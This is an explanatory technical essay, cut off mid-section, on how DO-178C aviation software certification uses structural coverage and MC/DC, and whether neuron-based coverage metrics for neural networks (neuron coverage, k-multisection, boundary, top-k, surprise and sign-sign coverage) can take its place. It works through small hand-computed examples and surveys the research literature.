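# Neuron coverage as a substitute for code coverage in testing and certifying neural networks

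## What structural coverage does in aircraft software certification, and why neural networks do not fit it

Structural coverage is the share of a program's structural elements, such as its statements or decisions, that a set of tests has exercised. Developers of critical aircraft software normally have to measure it to get an aviation authority's approval, and the measure is more demanding when a failure would have worse consequences. Neural networks fit this practice badly because almost everything that matters about a network's behaviour lies in numbers set by training, while the code around those numbers is short and does much the same thing every time. Since 2017 researchers have proposed measures that count parts of the network instead of parts of the code. The first and simplest is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least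 one test input. Whether such a count can replace code coverage depends on the purpose of code coverage, which is unusually explicit in aviation.

### Coverage as a check on the tests

The governing document is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C a month later. It is guidance, and a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes it as an acceptable means of showing compliance but not the only one. Anyone who uses it should satisfy all the objectives for the software's level. A developer may propose another route, but *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) points out that nobody can be certain the authority will accept it.

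A safety assessment of the system determines the design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. Levels B and A each add a structural coverage criterion to those required at the level below.

| Design assurance level | Structural coverage that the tests must achieve |
|---|---|
| A | statement, decision, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) |
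| B | statement and decision |
| C | statement |
| D and E | none |

At level D, developers have to show that tests cover the high-level requirements, but they don't have to measure statement coverage. This makes level D easier for a neural network than the levels above it. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel reviewed the level D objectives for a network that detects airport signs and concluded that a developer could meet them all. They listed structural coverage among the objectives that become a problem from level C upwards.

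The order of work matters more than the coverage criteria. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes this order for DO-178B, and its successor, DO-178C, kept it. Engineers first write tests for each requirement, using both normal and abnormal inputs, and check that every requirement has a test. After that, they measure which parts of the code those tests executed.

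They need this last step because a full set of requirements-based tests can still leave some of the code's behaviour untested. Two programmers can implement the same requirement quite differently. In an example from the tutorial, a requirement to monitor a stop light might become "red is on if the red light is on" or "red is on if neither green nor yellow is on", and the tester may not know which. Code can also contain behaviour that is not in any requirement, so nobody would write a requirements-based test for it.

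When the measurement turns up code that no test reached, somebody has to explain it. There are four possible explanations:

- a test is missing for a requirement that exists;
- a requirement is missing for something the code rightly does;
- the code is dead, which means that it serves no requirement and should not be there;
- the code is deactivated, which means that it is there on purpose but does not run in this configuration.

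NASA's software engineering handbook gives the same four and requires the project manager to act on each.

One of the tutorial's exercises shows how this helps catch a mistake. The requirement is A and (B xor C), where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true. The programmer typed B instead of A, so the code computes B and (B xor C). Four tests derived from the requirement all pass. But when B is false, the faulty code returns false whatever the xor produces, so tests with B false cannot show whether the xor affects the result, and the analysis reports a gap. The engineer goes back to the requirement to write the missing test, say with A true, B false and C true. The requirement gives true, but the code gives false. The coverage gap prompted the engineer to write this test, and comparing its result with the requirement exposed the fault.

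For the same reason, engineers may not close a gap by looking at the unexecuted code and inventing an input that reaches it. Hayhurst and colleagues quote official guidance that tests written from the code cannot reveal a requirement the programmer forgot to implement, and that testers who write them are tempted to take whatever the code does as the expected result. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a comparison of the two editions, DO-178C made the rule firmer by stating clearly that only tests based on requirements count towards structural coverage.

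### MC/DC, worked through

Statement coverage is the weakest of the criteria. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example with two lines of code. The first divides z by x if x > 1 and y = 0, and the second adds 1 to z if z = 2 or y > 1. A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 executes every statement, but it would still pass if the programmer had written "or" instead of "and" in the first line. A copy of a program with a defect like this planted deliberately is called a mutant, and researchers use mutants of both programs and networks to find out whether a set of tests detects defects.

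Decision coverage requires tests to make every decision come out both true and false. MC/DC also covers the conditions within each decision, which are the simple true-or-false expressions that "and", "or" and "not" combine. Tests must make each condition both true and false and show that it can change the outcome on its own. In the classic form, this means changing one condition while all the others stay fixed. Hayhurst and colleagues take the core of this definition from *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (1994), by Chilenski and Miller, who worked at Boeing and Rockwell.

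Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the criterion with the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4). Four tests are enough:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 isolate the condition a > 3, because only that condition differs between them and the decision changes from true to false. Tests 3 and 4 isolate b = 0 in the same way, and tests 1 and 4 isolate c ≠ 4.

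Tests 1 and 2 alone make every condition, and the decision, both true and false. Adding tests 3 and 4 can expose errors that the first two miss. For example, a mutant that leaves out b = 0, so that the code reads (a > 3) and (c ≠ 4), gives the right answer on tests 1, 2 and 3 but returns false on test 4, where the correct program returns true.

MC/DC is attractive because it needs far fewer tests than trying every combination when a decision has many conditions. A decision with n independent conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2^n for every combination. This difference matters for only a few decisions in aircraft software. In five pieces of level A equipment from 1995, Hayhurst and colleagues report some 20,000 logical expressions, of which about four in five had a single condition and two had 36 or more. MC/DC can cover a decision with 36 independent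 conditions in 37 tests, while testing every combination would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

MC/DC depends on how the programmer lays out the logic. If one statement computes "B or C" and the next combines the result with D, a set of tests can achieve MC/DC on both statements but not on the equivalent single line, "(B or C) and D". Some decisions also cannot satisfy the classic form of MC/DC. In "(A and B) or (A and C)", for example, a tester cannot change the first A while holding the second fixed. DO-178C therefore officially accepts a variant called masking MC/DC, in which the analyst uses the logic of the expression to show that a condition affected the outcome, even if other conditions also changed.

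### What happens when the program is a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron is a small computation. It multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most popular activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. With previous outputs v₁ to vₘ, weights w₁ to wₘ and bias b, the neuron computes

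u = b + w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ, and its output is max(0, u).

A neuron is "on" when the sum is positive and "off" when it is negative. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does well on a large collection of examples.

Sun and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and biases of zero. The three neurons of its first hidden layer compute the sums 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. The input (0, 1) gives 1, −2 and 1, so the neurons are on, off and on. The input (0, −1) gives −1, 2 and −1, the exact opposite. As far as the network is concerned these are very different cases. As far as the code is concerned they are the same, because the inference code, the part that runs the trained network, amounts to something like this:

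```
for each hidden layer
    for each neuron in the layer
        sum = bias of this neuron
        for each neuron in the previous layer
            sum = sum + weight * output of that neuron
        if sum < 0 then sum = 0
        output of this neuron = sum
```

Every input runs every line. Apart from the loops, the only decision is whether the sum is below zero. That decision has one condition, and the input (0, 1) makes it true for one neuron and false for another in a single run. So one test achieves statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC on this code, which is all the coverage the table above lists for level A.

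Real inference software is longer, but the result hardly changes. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which introduced neuron coverage, reported that for most of the systems tested, a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Measuring coverage of the inference code is still useful because it can reveal a dead routine or an untested error handler, but it reveals almost nothing about what the network has learned.

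Hayhurst and colleagues addressed a smaller version of this problem in their tutorial, long before anyone proposed using deep networks in aircraft. Programmers sometimes pack many true-or-false values into one machine word and combine them with bit-wise operations. Some argued that these operations are just arithmetic and therefore exempt from MC/DC. They rejected this argument because a developer could then write all logic in that form and never have to achieve MC/DC, against the intent of the objective. A neural network also makes its decisions through arithmetic, on a far larger scale, though developers do not use it to avoid MC/DC.

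DO-178C has a category, called a parameter data item, for data that shapes what a program does. It is a configuration table or database that developers produce separately from the executable code. Under certain conditions they may also verify it separately, by checking the file against requirements for its structure, attributes and, where applicable, values. A file of neural network weights looks like a parameter data item, but nobody can say what an individual weight should be, as an engineer usually can for an entry in a configuration table. Requirements could fix the file's format and the range of its numbers, but that would leave the learned behaviour about as unexamined as before.

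### Either one test or far too many

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) argue in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* that MC/DC is either too easy or too hard to satisfy, depending on the network's activation function. If the neurons use the arctangent, a smooth curve, the network contains no if-then-else, so one test satisfies MC/DC. If they use ReLU, every neuron contains an if-then-else, and MC/DC becomes intractable because the number of possible branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The largest network in their case study apparently had four layers of 60 neurons, which allows up to 2 to the power 240 on/off patterns, a 73-digit number.

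This number is an upper limit because the weights rule some patterns out. The three neurons in the first layer of the toy network above could in principle form eight patterns, but only six occur, ignoring inputs that land exactly on a line where a neuron switches. Each neuron switches along a straight line through the origin of the input plane, and the three lines divide the plane into six regions, one for each pattern. Even with some patterns ruled out, exhaustive testing is still impractical for a network of any useful size.

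The second half of the dilemma is overstated, at least on the definitions that Hayhurst and colleagues give. If each ReLU counts as a decision with one condition, MC/DC requires only that every neuron be on in some test and off in another. A network of n neurons then has 2n outcomes to cover, and each test covers n of them at once. Some outcomes may be hard or impossible to reach, but their number grows only linearly with the number of neurons. The number that grows exponentially is that of on/off patterns across the whole network, and DO-178C requires nothing comparable of ordinary software at any level. The argument by Cheng and colleagues shows that the number of tests needed depends on what is counted. One test can cover every line of inference code, but no practical number can cover every pattern of the whole network. Neuron coverage lies between these extremes, close to the count of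 2n, and so do the criteria with which Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers.

A middle course makes coverage feasible to measure but not necessarily meaningful, and Cheng's later objection on this second point seems more serious. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018), which he wrote with two co-authors, argues that a condition in ordinary code describes a scenario. For example, a programmer writes c ≠ 4 because the case c = 4 calls for something different. Nobody can enforce the meaning of an individual neuron in that way. Engineers can only study it afterwards, by a kind of reverse engineering, so Cheng and his co-authors expected little direct benefit from criteria built on a network's internal structure. They proposed a criterion based on the space of inputs instead, but their objection does not depend on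 it.

Suppose that no test has activated a certain neuron. In ordinary software, the engineer would try to trace the unreached code to a requirement, then use the result to choose among the four explanations. A neuron usually has no requirement to trace it to. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies software testers, makes a similar point in its *CTAI Syllabus v2.0*, issued in April 2026. It says that the requirements for many AI systems begin as vague goals and reach the system implicitly, through the training data, so traceability from requirement to implementation can be inadequate. Luettig and colleagues add that it is still an open question how much testing is sufficient for machine learning.

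In 2017, Cheng and colleagues proposed replacing MC/DC for neural networks with formal analysis, which uses mathematical proof to establish facts about a network's outputs. Their example was a network that suggests manoeuvres to a car on a motorway. They trained versions of different sizes on the same data and computed the highest sideways speed that each could suggest towards a lane occupied by another vehicle. For five of them, this ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, and not all the networks were guaranteed to meet the safety property. A coverage report on the inference code would not have shown these differences, since the same loops can run every version. The proofs were slow, though, and one took almost four hours. For the largest network, the solver ran out of time before it found the maximum, although it did prove in about three hours that the speed could never exceed 3 metres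 per second.

### Deciding whether an output is wrong

A test is of little use without a test oracle, which is a way to tell a right output from a wrong one. In aircraft software, the requirement provides the oracle. Under official guidance on coverage, code counts as exercised only if it has run and someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it. Inputs that only activate neurons would not meet that definition.

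The usual oracle for a network is a person who labels each input with the correct answer. This is expensive, and hardly practical when a program generates thousands of inputs. ISTQB lists the difficulty of defining test oracles among the particular challenges of machine learning. Pei and colleagues avoided labelling by running several networks built for the same task on the same input. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. The method cannot detect an error that all the networks share.

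Adversarial examples offer another way to get a test oracle. These are inputs altered slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that the network gets them wrong. Because a person can see no difference, the correct answer for the original still holds for the altered copy, which gives the tester an oracle without extra work. This convenience partly explains why Sun and colleagues, among others, treat adversarial examples as the "bugs" that a test criterion ought to find. An adversarial example is a fault in the sense that the output is wrong, but it is much less clear that it resembles the failures an aircraft would meet in service, where usually nobody has altered the camera image to fool the network.

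### The purposes of coverage in DO-178C

Why have structural coverage at all? The official answer stands in a companion document to DO-178B, from which Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce it, and it explains the coverage objectives that DO-178C carried over. Structural coverage analysis complements requirements-based testing in three ways:

1. It provides evidence that testing has verified the code structure to the degree that the software's level requires. Developers and authorities thereby share a criterion for when to stop.
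2. It helps to demonstrate the absence of unintended functions. Code without a requirement behind it may never run in a requirements-based test, so code that no test has reached is where an unintended function could remain unnoticed.
3. It establishes how thorough the requirements-based tests are. A gap can point to a missing test, or to a requirement that nobody wrote down.

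## Coverage counted over single neurons, value ranges and layers

For neuron coverage and nearly all the metrics that followed it in 2018, a developer lists items inside the network, runs the tests and reports the share of items that at least one test reached. The metrics differ in the kind of item they count. Researchers still use these definitions. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied four of them to transformer-based language models, the family that includes GPT-2 and LLaMA.

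### A network small enough to work by hand

Take an invented network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of ReLU neurons. The first layer has three neurons:

n₁ = max(0, x), n₂ = max(0, y), n₃ = max(0, x − y)

The second layer has two:

n₄ = max(0, n₁ − n₃), n₅ = max(0, n₂ − n₁)

An output layer would follow, but the examples here leave it out of the count. Suppose that the training inputs included every combination of x and y from 0 to 10. Each of the five neurons then produced outputs from 0 to 10 during training. Four test inputs give these outputs:

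| Test | Input (x, y) | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | n₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 3) | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 6) | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | (4, 6) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | (13, 1) | 13 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

Test 4 differs from the others because x = 13 lies outside anything the network met in training.

### Neuron coverage

Write T for the set of tests, N for the set of neurons and v(n, x) for the output of neuron n on input x. With a threshold t, neuron coverage (NC) is

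NC = |{n in N : v(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of". The formula that Pei and colleagues printed has "for all" instead of "for some", which would require every test to activate the neuron. Their text makes clear that one test is enough, and later restatements, such as the one in *Identifying phase transitions in physical systems with neural networks* (2024), follow the text.

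With a threshold of 0, test 1 activates every neuron in the example except n₅, so NC is 4/5, or 80%. Test 2 activates n₅ and brings NC to 100%, so no further test can change it. With a threshold of 5, none of the four tests activates n₄ or n₅, so together they reach only 60%.

NC was modelled on statement coverage. Pei and colleagues compare neurons to program statements because each uses the results of earlier ones to produce input for later ones. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, doubt that the similarity extends further. A test that executes a statement for the first time exercises some new function of the program, but a newly activated neuron may not indicate anything new, because a network's behaviour varies continuously and may depend on all the outputs together. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting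 Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, later built a metric called NLC on a similar view, using the way the outputs of a layer's neurons vary together.

An example that Pei and colleagues use to argue for better coverage also shows a limit of NC. They imagine a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. A clown's red nose would activate both, and the network might call the picture a car. Ordinary tests would probably miss this error because red noses are rare. But NC would not require a picture of a red nose either, because a picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would together cover both neurons.

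The threshold has a large effect on the score. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with five hidden neurons and one output neuron. For the same input, four of the six neurons count as covered at a threshold of 0, so NC is 0.67, but only one does at 0.75, so NC is 0.17. The effect is just as strong on real networks. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022), the standard test images gave ResNet20, a network that recognises objects in small colour pictures, an NC of 99% at a threshold of 0.5 and 14% at 0.75.

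Many implementations also rescale each layer's outputs for each input before applying the threshold, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, objected that this makes "larger than the threshold" mean different things for different inputs. In the invented network, n₂ outputs 3 on test 1, which is the lowest output in its layer and becomes 0. On test 2, n₁ outputs 2, but the outputs in its layer range from 0 to 6, so the 2 becomes 0.33. At a threshold of 0.2, the output of 2 therefore covers its neuron, while the larger output of 3 does not. Ma and colleagues also objected to using one threshold for every neuron, because some neurons have small outputs that hardly vary, and a threshold slightly too high for them makes them impossible to cover.

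Even the number of neurons is partly a matter of convention. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons in a steering network based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design. Harel-Canada and colleagues took their version of the network from the same project and count 82,669. The gap most likely comes from the convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the image. The filter can be counted as one neuron or as a separate neuron at each position. For a certification rule requiring 90% neuron coverage to be meaningful, it would therefore have to specify the threshold, the rescaling and how to count neurons.

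Usman and colleagues found a neuron in a small digit recogniser that no test had activated. The network may not need the neuron, they suggested, or the tests may have missed something. Without a requirement behind the neuron, an engineer cannot easily tell which explanation is right. In the invented network, it is easy to see that n₅ is on only when y is greater than x, and to write a test for that case. In a real network, the usual way to activate a neuron is to let a program adjust an input until the neuron's output rises. This derives the test from the implementation, which aviation guidance rules out for code.

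### Ranges that the training data set

Ma and colleagues replaced the common threshold with a separate range for each neuron, from the lowest output it produced on the training data, low(n), to the highest, high(n). They called this range the neuron's major function region. They used the training data because training largely determines how a neuron behaves. Comparing a neuron's outputs on the tests with the full distribution of its outputs on the training data would be ideal, but it would take too much computation for a large network, so they used only the two extremes.

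K-multisection neuron coverage divides this region into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

KMNC = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

It has no direct counterpart among the code coverage criteria. It is probably closest to equivalence partitioning, in which testers divide a program's possible inputs into ranges and try each one.

With k = 4, the sections for every neuron in the example are 0 to 2.5, 2.5 to 5, 5 to 7.5 and 7.5 to 10. Test 1 puts each neuron's value in one section, so it covers 5 of the 20 sections, or 25%. Tests 1 to 3 cover 11 of 20, or 55%, although NC at threshold 0 reaches 100% after two tests. One of the nine missing sections is the top one for n₂, so the engineer can try a larger y.

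*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) points out that a single input can never score more than 1/k. An input scores less if some neurons leave their training range, so test 4 alone scores only 15%. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on choosing which tests to run first, notes that almost all single tests therefore have the same score. Testers can use the metric to compare whole test suites, but it helps little in choosing between two inputs.

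For the same reason, a suite needs at least k tests to reach 100%. Ma and colleagues used k = 1,000 and k = 10,000 with the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At k = 10,000, full coverage would require that no two images put the same neuron in the same section. LeNet-4, a small digit recogniser, scored 70.4% at k = 1,000 and 39.7% at k = 10,000.

There are also too many gaps for anyone to read through, let alone explain. ResNet-50, the largest network they tested, has 94,059 neurons by their count, which makes about 940 million sections at k = 10,000. A sample of 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 categories, covered 22.8% of them, leaving some 726 million gaps.

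### Outputs beyond the training range

Two more metrics from Ma and colleagues concern outputs outside the major function region. Each neuron has a lower corner region, below low(n), and an upper one, above high(n). Let L be the number of neurons that some test pushes into the lower region and U the number that some test pushes into the upper region. Boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage are then

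NBC = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC = U / |N|

These criteria resemble boundary-value testing, in which testers try inputs at and just beyond the edges of the permitted range. Boundary-value testers take those edges from a specification, but here they come from the most extreme examples in the training data. One corrupted training image could widen a neuron's range and make its corner region harder to reach.

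Tests 1 to 3 of the example score 0% on both metrics. Test 4 raises n₁ to 13 and n₃ to 12, which gives 20% (2/10) for boundary coverage and 40% (2/5) for strong activation. Boundary coverage cannot exceed 50% in this network. All five neurons already reached 0 in training, and a ReLU neuron cannot output less than 0, so no test can reach the five lower regions.

In practice, too, Ma and colleagues usually found strong activation coverage to be higher than boundary coverage, and they suggested ReLU as the reason. In a steering network that Kim and colleagues tested, strong activation coverage was twice boundary coverage at every step, allowing for rounding. By the formulas, this means no test reached any neuron's lower region.

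Tests that resemble the training data should rarely push neurons outside their training range, so low boundary coverage does not show a defect in the tests. Usman and colleagues measured boundary coverage of 2% on TinyTaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway centre line from a very coarse camera image. They took the low score as a sign that the test images were close to the training images.

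An output can be out of range for different reasons. If x and y in the example are readings from sensors that cannot exceed 10, test 4 is an impossible input, and a good result on it has little value. If the sensors can reach 15, test 4 shows a gap in the training data. An output can also be out of range because the combination of readings is new, even though each reading is ordinary. If x and y had always been within 3 of each other in training, n₃ would have a range of 0 to 3, and test 1, with an output of 6, would count as a corner case.

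Boundary coverage gives credit in all these cases and cannot distinguish between them. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reports the same weakness in NC, k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, none of which can separate valid from invalid inputs among those that existing tools generate. For certification, the relevant limit is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. DO-178C calls for tests with abnormal inputs, so some tests outside the ODD are legitimate. But to reach 100% boundary coverage, a developer would have to push every neuron past both ends of its range, and many of the inputs that did so might never occur in service. Full boundary coverage is therefore probably not a sensible goal for a network, even though full statement coverage is a sensible goal for ordinary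 code.

The figures also vary widely between studies. On the standard MNIST test images, Ma and colleagues report boundary coverage of 43.3% for LeNet-1, the smallest of their digit recognisers. Usman and colleagues report 0.87% for a network of the same name on the same images. The two groups trained their copies separately, and Usman and colleagues' copy was less accurate than the usual versions, so both figures may be right. Small changes in the definition can also change the figures. When Ma and colleagues moved each bound outwards by half a standard deviation of the neuron's outputs, the score for LeNet-4 fell from 9.1% to 0.7%.

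### The most active neurons in a layer

A neuron can also stand out by comparison with its neighbours. Top-k neuron coverage, again from Ma and colleagues, is the share of neurons that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one test:

TKNC = |{n in N : n is among the k highest outputs in its layer for some x in T}| / |N|

Top-k neuron coverage is based on the idea that the most active neurons in each layer indicate what the network is mainly doing. Like neuron coverage (NC), it counts neurons one at a time, so it also resembles statement coverage.

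With k = 1, test 1 covers n₁ and n₄, and test 2 covers n₂ and n₅, which brings coverage to 80%. Tests 3 and 4 add nothing. No input from the training range can cover the remaining neuron, n₃, outright. When y is not negative, x − y cannot exceed x, so n₃ can at best tie with n₁. An engineer who saw only the score would not know whether to write another test or stop. Code has unreachable parts too, but an engineer can usually recognise them by reading the code.

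A top-k neuron pattern records the combination of leading neurons across all layers. With k = 1, test 1 produces the pattern (n₁, n₄), test 2 produces (n₂, n₅) and test 3 produces (n₂, n₄). Test 3 therefore adds a new pattern, although it does not change top-1 coverage. Test 4 repeats the pattern of test 1. Yan and colleagues compare these patterns with path coverage, which counts the different routes execution can take through a program.

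The metric is a count, not a percentage. In the example, three neurons in one layer and two in the next allow six combinations in principle, but apart from ties only three can occur within the training range. Nobody can work out how many can occur in a large network, so the engineer has no list of missing patterns and no gap to explain. The count is also uninformative on large networks. In Ma and colleagues' experiments on ResNet-50, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns, so the metric did little more than count the photographs.

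Here are the scores for the invented network as the suite grows:

| Metric | Test 1 | Tests 1–2 | Tests 1–3 | Tests 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NC, threshold 5 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| k-multisection, k = 4 | 25% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Boundary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Strong activation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Top-1 coverage | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
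| Top-1 patterns (count) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The suite of three tests achieves full, about half or zero coverage, depending on the metric. Results also vary for real test sets. Usman and colleagues report that the standard test images for ResNet20 scored 100% on NC at threshold 0, 71% on k-multisection coverage with k = 1,000 and under 6% on boundary coverage. None of these metrics measures how a neuron in one layer affects the next layer. Sun and colleagues designed sign-sign coverage, their counterpart of MC/DC, to do this.

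### Surprise coverage

Kim and colleagues objected to these counts for a different reason: they don't measure how far an output goes past a threshold or outside a range. They proposed measuring how unfamiliar each input is to the network, then checking that a test suite contains inputs with many degrees of unfamiliarity.

Both measures of surprise start from an input's activation trace, which is the list of outputs of all the neurons, or of those in a chosen layer. The first estimates how densely the traces of the training inputs cluster around the new trace. If the estimated density is f(x), the surprise is −log f(x), so an input in a sparse region gets a high value. The second works only for classifiers. It takes the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace in the class that the network has predicted, and divides it by the distance from that training trace to the nearest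 one in any other class.

Surprise coverage divides the values from 0 up to a limit U into n equal buckets:

SC = (buckets that contain at least one test) / n

Surprise coverage has no real counterpart among code metrics, since there is no fixed list of things to reach and an input can in theory be arbitrarily surprising. Kim and colleagues compare U, the upper limit on the surprise values counted, with the limit testers must set on path coverage because a program with loops can have infinitely many paths. Each test falls into at most one bucket of surprise values, so a suite needs at least as many tests as there are buckets to cover them all.

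An empty bucket is easier to interpret than an inactive neuron, because it means that no test had that degree of unfamiliarity. Empty buckets at the low end mean the suite lacks ordinary cases, but empty buckets at the high end may not be a problem. An extremely surprising input can be irrelevant, such as a picture of a traffic sign in a test of software that classifies photographs of animals.

Inputs with surprise above U are treated as irrelevant, and Kim and colleagues chose U by hand. For the density version, they set it to 2,000 for a digit recogniser and 5 for one of the steering networks. Coverage percentages therefore cannot be compared between networks. The measure also does not distinguish valid inputs from invalid ones, so a rare but real runway scene and a corrupted image could have the same surprise.

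### The original evidence

The original arguments for these metrics, made in 2017 and 2018, are now mostly of historical interest because later studies tested the metrics much more severely.

Pei and colleagues also ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, for tasks from recognising digits to detecting malicious software. Code coverage was again 100%, while NC at a threshold of 0.75 ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%. The full set of 10,000 MNIST test images raised NC to between 57.7% and 83.6% on the three digit recognisers. So NC can distinguish a suite of ten inputs from one of ten thousand, which code coverage cannot. This is a real but modest advantage, because almost any count over enough items, including a count of the inputs, would also distinguish them.

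Their next experiment tested whether different kinds of input activate different neurons. They compared 100 pairs of images of the same digit with 100 pairs of different digits, using a network of 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 of these on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. NC therefore responds to the variety of inputs in a test suite. The result also suggests that adding a new digit raises NC much more than adding another example of a digit already present, even if the network makes most of its mistakes on unusual examples of one digit.

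Pei and colleagues also searched for images on which several networks disagreed, once with NC as an additional goal and once without. In three runs, adding the goal raised NC by little more than one percentage point, while the average distance between the generated images and their originals grew by 7% to 30%. The number of disagreements fell each time, from 871 to 776 in the first run. They argued that the larger distance meant greater diversity, and that many of the lost disagreements would have repeated the same underlying error. But distance from the original measures how much an image has changed, not how many different errors the images expose.

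Retraining on images from this search improved accuracy by 1 to 3% more than retraining on the same number of random or adversarial images. The search optimized for disagreement as well as coverage, so the result doesn't show how much NC contributed.

Ma and colleagues measured coverage on a standard test set, added an equal number of adversarial examples made with one of four attack methods, and measured it again. For LeNet-4, one attack raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%, strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7% and the number of top-1 patterns from 787 to 1,395. Top-1 coverage rose only from 62.2% to 66.2%, and NC hardly changed at any of the four thresholds they tried. They concluded that their own metrics, unlike NC, were sensitive to inputs that expose defects, but added that higher coverage does not necessarily reveal new defects.

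An obvious weakness of this design is that the enlarged suites were twice the size of the original, and coverage can only rise as a suite grows. Ma and colleagues did not report how the same number of additional natural images would have affected coverage. An experiment by Kim and colleagues partly answers this objection. They added altered images in batches of 1,000 to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures. The third batch raised strong activation coverage from 13.8% to 47.1%, far too much to be explained by a suite that grew by about a twelfth. The attack used to make that batch clearly pushed many neurons out of range.

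The fifth batch, from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that will fool the network, raised the same score by only half a point. Ma and colleagues had called this attack arguably the most effective of the four, yet in their tests adding 10,000 of its images left strong activation coverage on LeNet-4 unchanged at 13.5%.

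## Coverage of neuron pairs: the direct counterparts of MC/DC

Unlike the metrics described so far, MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. In 2018 Sun and colleagues, from two British universities and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, proposed four criteria that apply this idea to neural networks. They published a journal version in 2019 (Sun, Huang and colleagues, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*).

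In these criteria, a neuron counts as a decision and the neurons of the previous layer as its conditions. A neuron's weighted sum resembles a logical expression in that both combine several earlier results into one. Deeper neurons are thought to respond to more complex attributes of the input. The aim is therefore to test how simpler features affect more complex ones, as well as whether each feature appears.

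### Four kinds of change

A true-or-false condition can change in only one way. A neuron's output is a number, so Sun and colleagues had to define what counts as a change. They use two definitions:

- **Sign change.** A neuron has sign +1 if its sum, before the ReLU, is zero or more, and −1 if the sum is negative. Two tests change its sign if they switch it from on to off or the reverse. A sum of exactly zero counts as on.
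- **Value change.** The developer chooses a rule for what counts as a significant difference, for example that the sum at least doubles or moves by more than some amount d.

Each criterion applies to a pair of neurons, a condition neuron in one layer and a decision neuron in the next. Two tests together cover the pair if they meet all the requirements in a row of this table:

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Decision neuron |
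|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | changes sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Value-sign (VS) | changes value, keeps sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Sign-value (SV) | changes sign | keep their signs | changes value, keeps sign |
| Value-value (VV) | changes value, keeps sign | keep their signs | changes value, keeps sign |

The score is the share of pairs that some two tests in the suite cover:

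SS coverage = (pairs covered by at least one two-test combination) / (all pairs)

Sign-sign coverage is the closest to MC/DC. Sun and colleagues added the other three criteria because a decision neuron can switch on or off even when no neuron in the previous layer does, and because a small change to an image can cause a large change in the output.

### Do covered pairs show an independent effect?

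Sun and colleagues say that sign-sign coverage provides evidence that the condition neuron independently affects the sign of the decision neuron, and they give an example small enough to check.

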